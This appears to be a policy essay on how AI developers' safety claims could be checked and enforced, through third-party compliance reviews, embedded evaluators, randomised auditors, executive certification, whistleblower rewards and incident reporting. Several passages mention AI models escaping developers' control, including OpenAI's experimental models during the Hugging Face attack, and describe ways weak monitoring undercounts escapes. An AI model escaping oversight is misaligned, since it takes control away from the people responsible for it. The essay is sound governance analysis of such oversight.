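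| Shares became easier to trade after countries changed enforcement | Not directly, because investors in AI developers would not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe |

PCAOB inspectors may disagree with an auditor about how much evidence was enough, but they work from a published audit standard and long experience of what careless audits miss. Inspectors at an AI developer would have much less guidance and experience to draw on when judging whether its tests could reveal a dangerous model. The PCAOB results are therefore a good reason to give inspectors access to developers' records, but they are a weak basis for predicting how much safer inspection would make the models.

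## What can take the place of an authority that tests?

No US agency inspects AI developers the way the PCAOB inspects auditors, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over developers only in August 2026. Outside auditors, courts, employees and standard-setters can each do part of an enforcer's work, but each depends on others for the rest. For example, an auditor can test whether a developer keeps its promises but can't fine it for breaking them, and a court can punish a false statement only after someone has discovered it.

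### Checking a developer against its own framework

Since developers write their own safety frameworks, an outsider could at least check whether the developers follow them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework would keep the risk low enough even if the developer followed it fully. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to compliance reviews when the paper came out.

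Such a review can be limited or thorough. In the paper's "minimalist" version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads organisation charts and public documents whenever the developer asks it to. The developer then announces that a review took place, but doesn't publish the result or pause any work. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and technical experts also read internal reports, interview staff, and examine the monitoring systems and code every 12 months. The developer publishes a summary and puts certain work on hold until it complies in key areas. An obvious way to game the arrangement is to commission a minimalist review and advertise it as comprehensive.

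A reviewer can also translate the framework into controls, meaning specific steps that either happened or didn't. If a framework promises "appropriate" outside testing, for example, the control might be that two outside biologists test every new model for ten working days, and that the safety team answers their report in writing before release. The reviewer can check that from calendars and emails. But whoever writes the controls is interpreting the standard, and a developer that writes its own can choose ones it already meets.

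The evidence that reviews improve compliance is indirect. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and they note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. But in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, outside certification did not measurably reduce members' emissions. Reviews also create a security risk because reviewers handle sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

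Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge developers against regulations and industry best practice as well, which would cover part of adequacy. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the first level, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, which they recommend for the leading developers in the near term, the auditor sees more unpublished evidence and examines the whole company. An auditor could rule out that the developer had deceived it about something important only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

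Their warning that audits rarely catch deliberate fraud therefore applies to every AI audit a developer can buy today. An audit can still catch a developer that is careless or has fooled itself. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, so they know the work well and would gain if more developers had to commission it.

### The embedded evaluators

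In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge and promised them "employee-like access". This could matter because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains, outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but the trouble at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development.

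Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they were worried about their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

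Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator, with only METR in the top tier. In November OpenAI chose four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for two of them. These terms differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic.

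| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops and access close to an employee's | Anthropic can't block a report but can ask for redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI can request redactions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
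| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about models it uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

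In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the partners credible and their investigations valuable, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Judging by the published terms, he is right. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer to what the companies promised.

Transluce's restriction on internal models is the most serious, because the models that escaped were OpenAI's experimental ones. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but the public won't learn what they are.

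Embedded evaluators test compliance and sometimes interpret a standard, but they can't punish anyone or stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

### What METR could see and readers could not

METR's other reviews of Anthropic, which are separate from the September pledge, give some idea of how useful access is. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise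 the report. METR reviewed adequacy as well as compliance, and it caught an error that readers of the published report could not have found.

In its next public risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

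METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what sped up Anthropic's AI R&D would give other developers "a roadmap".

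That is a reasonable concern, though a company could also use it to withhold evidence that is merely embarrassing. Redactions are not always so heavy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could resolve much of the problem by reading the redacted pages itself, as PCAOB inspectors read auditors' files.

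### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute were required to get a private auditor to measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 of these plants over two years. For about half of the plants, they changed the system by assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated some of the auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

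Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. They often reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Their plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

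The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not fully separate the effects. The reform also had two advantages that AI evaluators mostly lack. Staff could measure the smoke again and compare the result with the auditor's figure, and Gujarat's regulator could punish plants. The regulator did so mainly in extreme cases, which probably explains why the worst polluters responded most. Responsible Care, by contrast, had no serious penalty.

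AI developers still choose their own evaluators, and some pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The usual cautionary example is Enron, whose auditor earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it.

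METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments, but they still need developers to give them access. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The investigators told Reuters they stood by their findings, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

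Random assignment would remove that pressure if developers could not refuse the evaluator assigned to them, which would probably require a law. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not remove it. Back-checking would also partly work here. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the first one's tests and expose careless or invented results. Back-checking would be less useful for a judgement that a risk is "acceptable", because the second evaluator could only add another opinion.

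### Punishing the claim

Courts can punish a false statement about safety without deciding how safe a model is. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies this method to company accounts. A listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the law's requirements faces up to a $1 million fine and ten years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years. The penalty *F* then falls on the executive as well as on the company, and the prison term can't be passed on to shareholders.

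A safety certificate could work similarly. An executive might certify that the developer ran every test its framework requires, that the system card includes every important result, and that she knows of no undisclosed loss of control. A court could compare each statement with the company's records. OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents, then told California's investigators about more than 80. An executive who had to certify the first number might have asked her staff how they counted before signing.

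The phrase "to their knowledge" lets executives defend a false certification by saying they didn't know it was false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for a false certification under the act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. An executive who suspects bad news therefore has some reason not to ask about it. The duty to evaluate the company's controls is supposed to limit this by making ignorance harder to excuse.

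Vague statements are also legally safer than precise ones. American courts often dismiss investors' claims over general assurances, such as a commitment to safety, because they consider such assurances "puffery" on which no reasonable investor would rely. California's SB 53 likewise exempts reasonable statements that a developer makes in good faith. California's suit against OpenAI should test how far older consumer law reaches. Careful executives will learn to promise less unless the law prescribes what a certificate must contain.

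Securities law may soon partly take the place of an authority that tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in early November that Anthropic planned to list its shares that month. Investors in a listed developer can sue if it misleads them about something material, which could include its safety record. But they sue over losses on their shares, and a developer can often avoid liability by saying nothing.

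### Employees and incident reports

Someone still has to discover that a statement is false, and in fraud cases it is often an employee. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare workers may also have had better evidence, but the difference suggests rewards help.

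Whistleblowers give an enforcer the evidence it needs, but they don't do its work. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations but offers them no reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of SB 53 would earn an employee $100,000 to $300,000, which may not be enough for a well-paid researcher to risk a career. Small penalties therefore weaken the incentive to report violations as well as the incentive to comply.

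If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's embedded evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, but someone who wants to report a skipped test in confidence still can't safely start with them. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. His dismissal may have had nothing to do with that role, but it could still make his former colleagues more cautious.

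Incident reporting relies on the developer to supply the evidence. It works best for events that someone else will notice anyway, because the developer then gains little by keeping quiet. For other events, a developer can report fewer incidents by defining them narrowly or monitoring its models less. Suppose two developers each have 50 escapes a year. If one detects 40 and the other detects 5, the second will look eight times safer even if both report honestly. Legislators could counter this by setting a higher penalty when an outsider discovers the incident first, and by requiring developers to keep the logs needed to find incidents they missed.

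Heavy penalties for the incidents themselves can also discourage reporting. To reduce this problem in American aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential reports from pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report their unintentional violations to NASA within ten days. An AI regulator could do the same for near misses, but should keep the penalties for incidents that developers conceal.

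### Who would audit the auditors?

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Reuters points out that the accord does not specify how to conduct the reviews. A signatory could apparently meet the first deadline with something close to the minimalist compliance review.

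Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the board's standards, and the board could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would do all three of an enforcer's jobs in overseeing the auditors, and the auditors would test the developers. Audits were better in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors, which is some evidence that a second layer of oversight helps. Common terms would also make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient evaluator. But the board could become lenient itself if developers or large audit firms dominated it or its funding ran short.

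It would also have trouble deciding what a good safety test is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" in which researchers test a model. The first standards would therefore do better to cover the conditions of an audit, such as what the auditor must be able to see, which conflicts of interest disqualify an auditor and what the auditor must disclose.

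The AI Evaluator Forum has already published minimum operating conditions, called AEF-1, and Transluce will use them to document the limits it worked under at OpenAI. But evaluators and developers are free to ignore the forum's standard, which puts the forum in much the same position as the International Accounting Standards Committee in the 1990s.

### When should principles become rules?

Schuett, Anderljung and their co-authors want governments to add rules to principles as they learn more. The close oversight they call for would also teach governments much of what they need to know to write those rules. A regulator that can see how five developers test for the same danger can compare the methods and require the best one. If it sees only what the developers publish, it may choose a method because it is described well.

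The main objection is that early rules lock in the wrong measures, and AI's short history partly supports this. In 2024 a legislator might reasonably have required outsiders to test every finished model before release, much as companies had promised the White House. A developer could have obeyed that rule and still lost control of a model during development. A legal limit based on METR's time horizon would have stopped working within months, once METR could no longer measure the newest models reliably. Companies also arrange their activities around numerical limits, as they did with the American lease thresholds, and may then resist any change to them.

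The objection is much weaker against rules about evidence. Legislators could require developers to keep their test logs for a fixed period, let an assigned evaluator read them, list the tests they abandoned and report every known escape. These rules don't depend on a theory of what makes a model dangerous. An unnecessary one would waste money and staff time, but a mistaken threshold for danger could do far more harm, because a model that scored just below it would appear safe.

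Legislators could therefore set firm rules about evidence now and leave "acceptable risk" as a principle for longer. They could also set any numerical threshold to expire after a year or two unless someone shows that it still measures something useful.

Waiting also has a drawback, because companies set their own standards in the meantime. The accord's signatories have promised to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. If Just Security is right that courts and regulators start from whatever documents exist, those standards could shape later law even though no public body wrote them.
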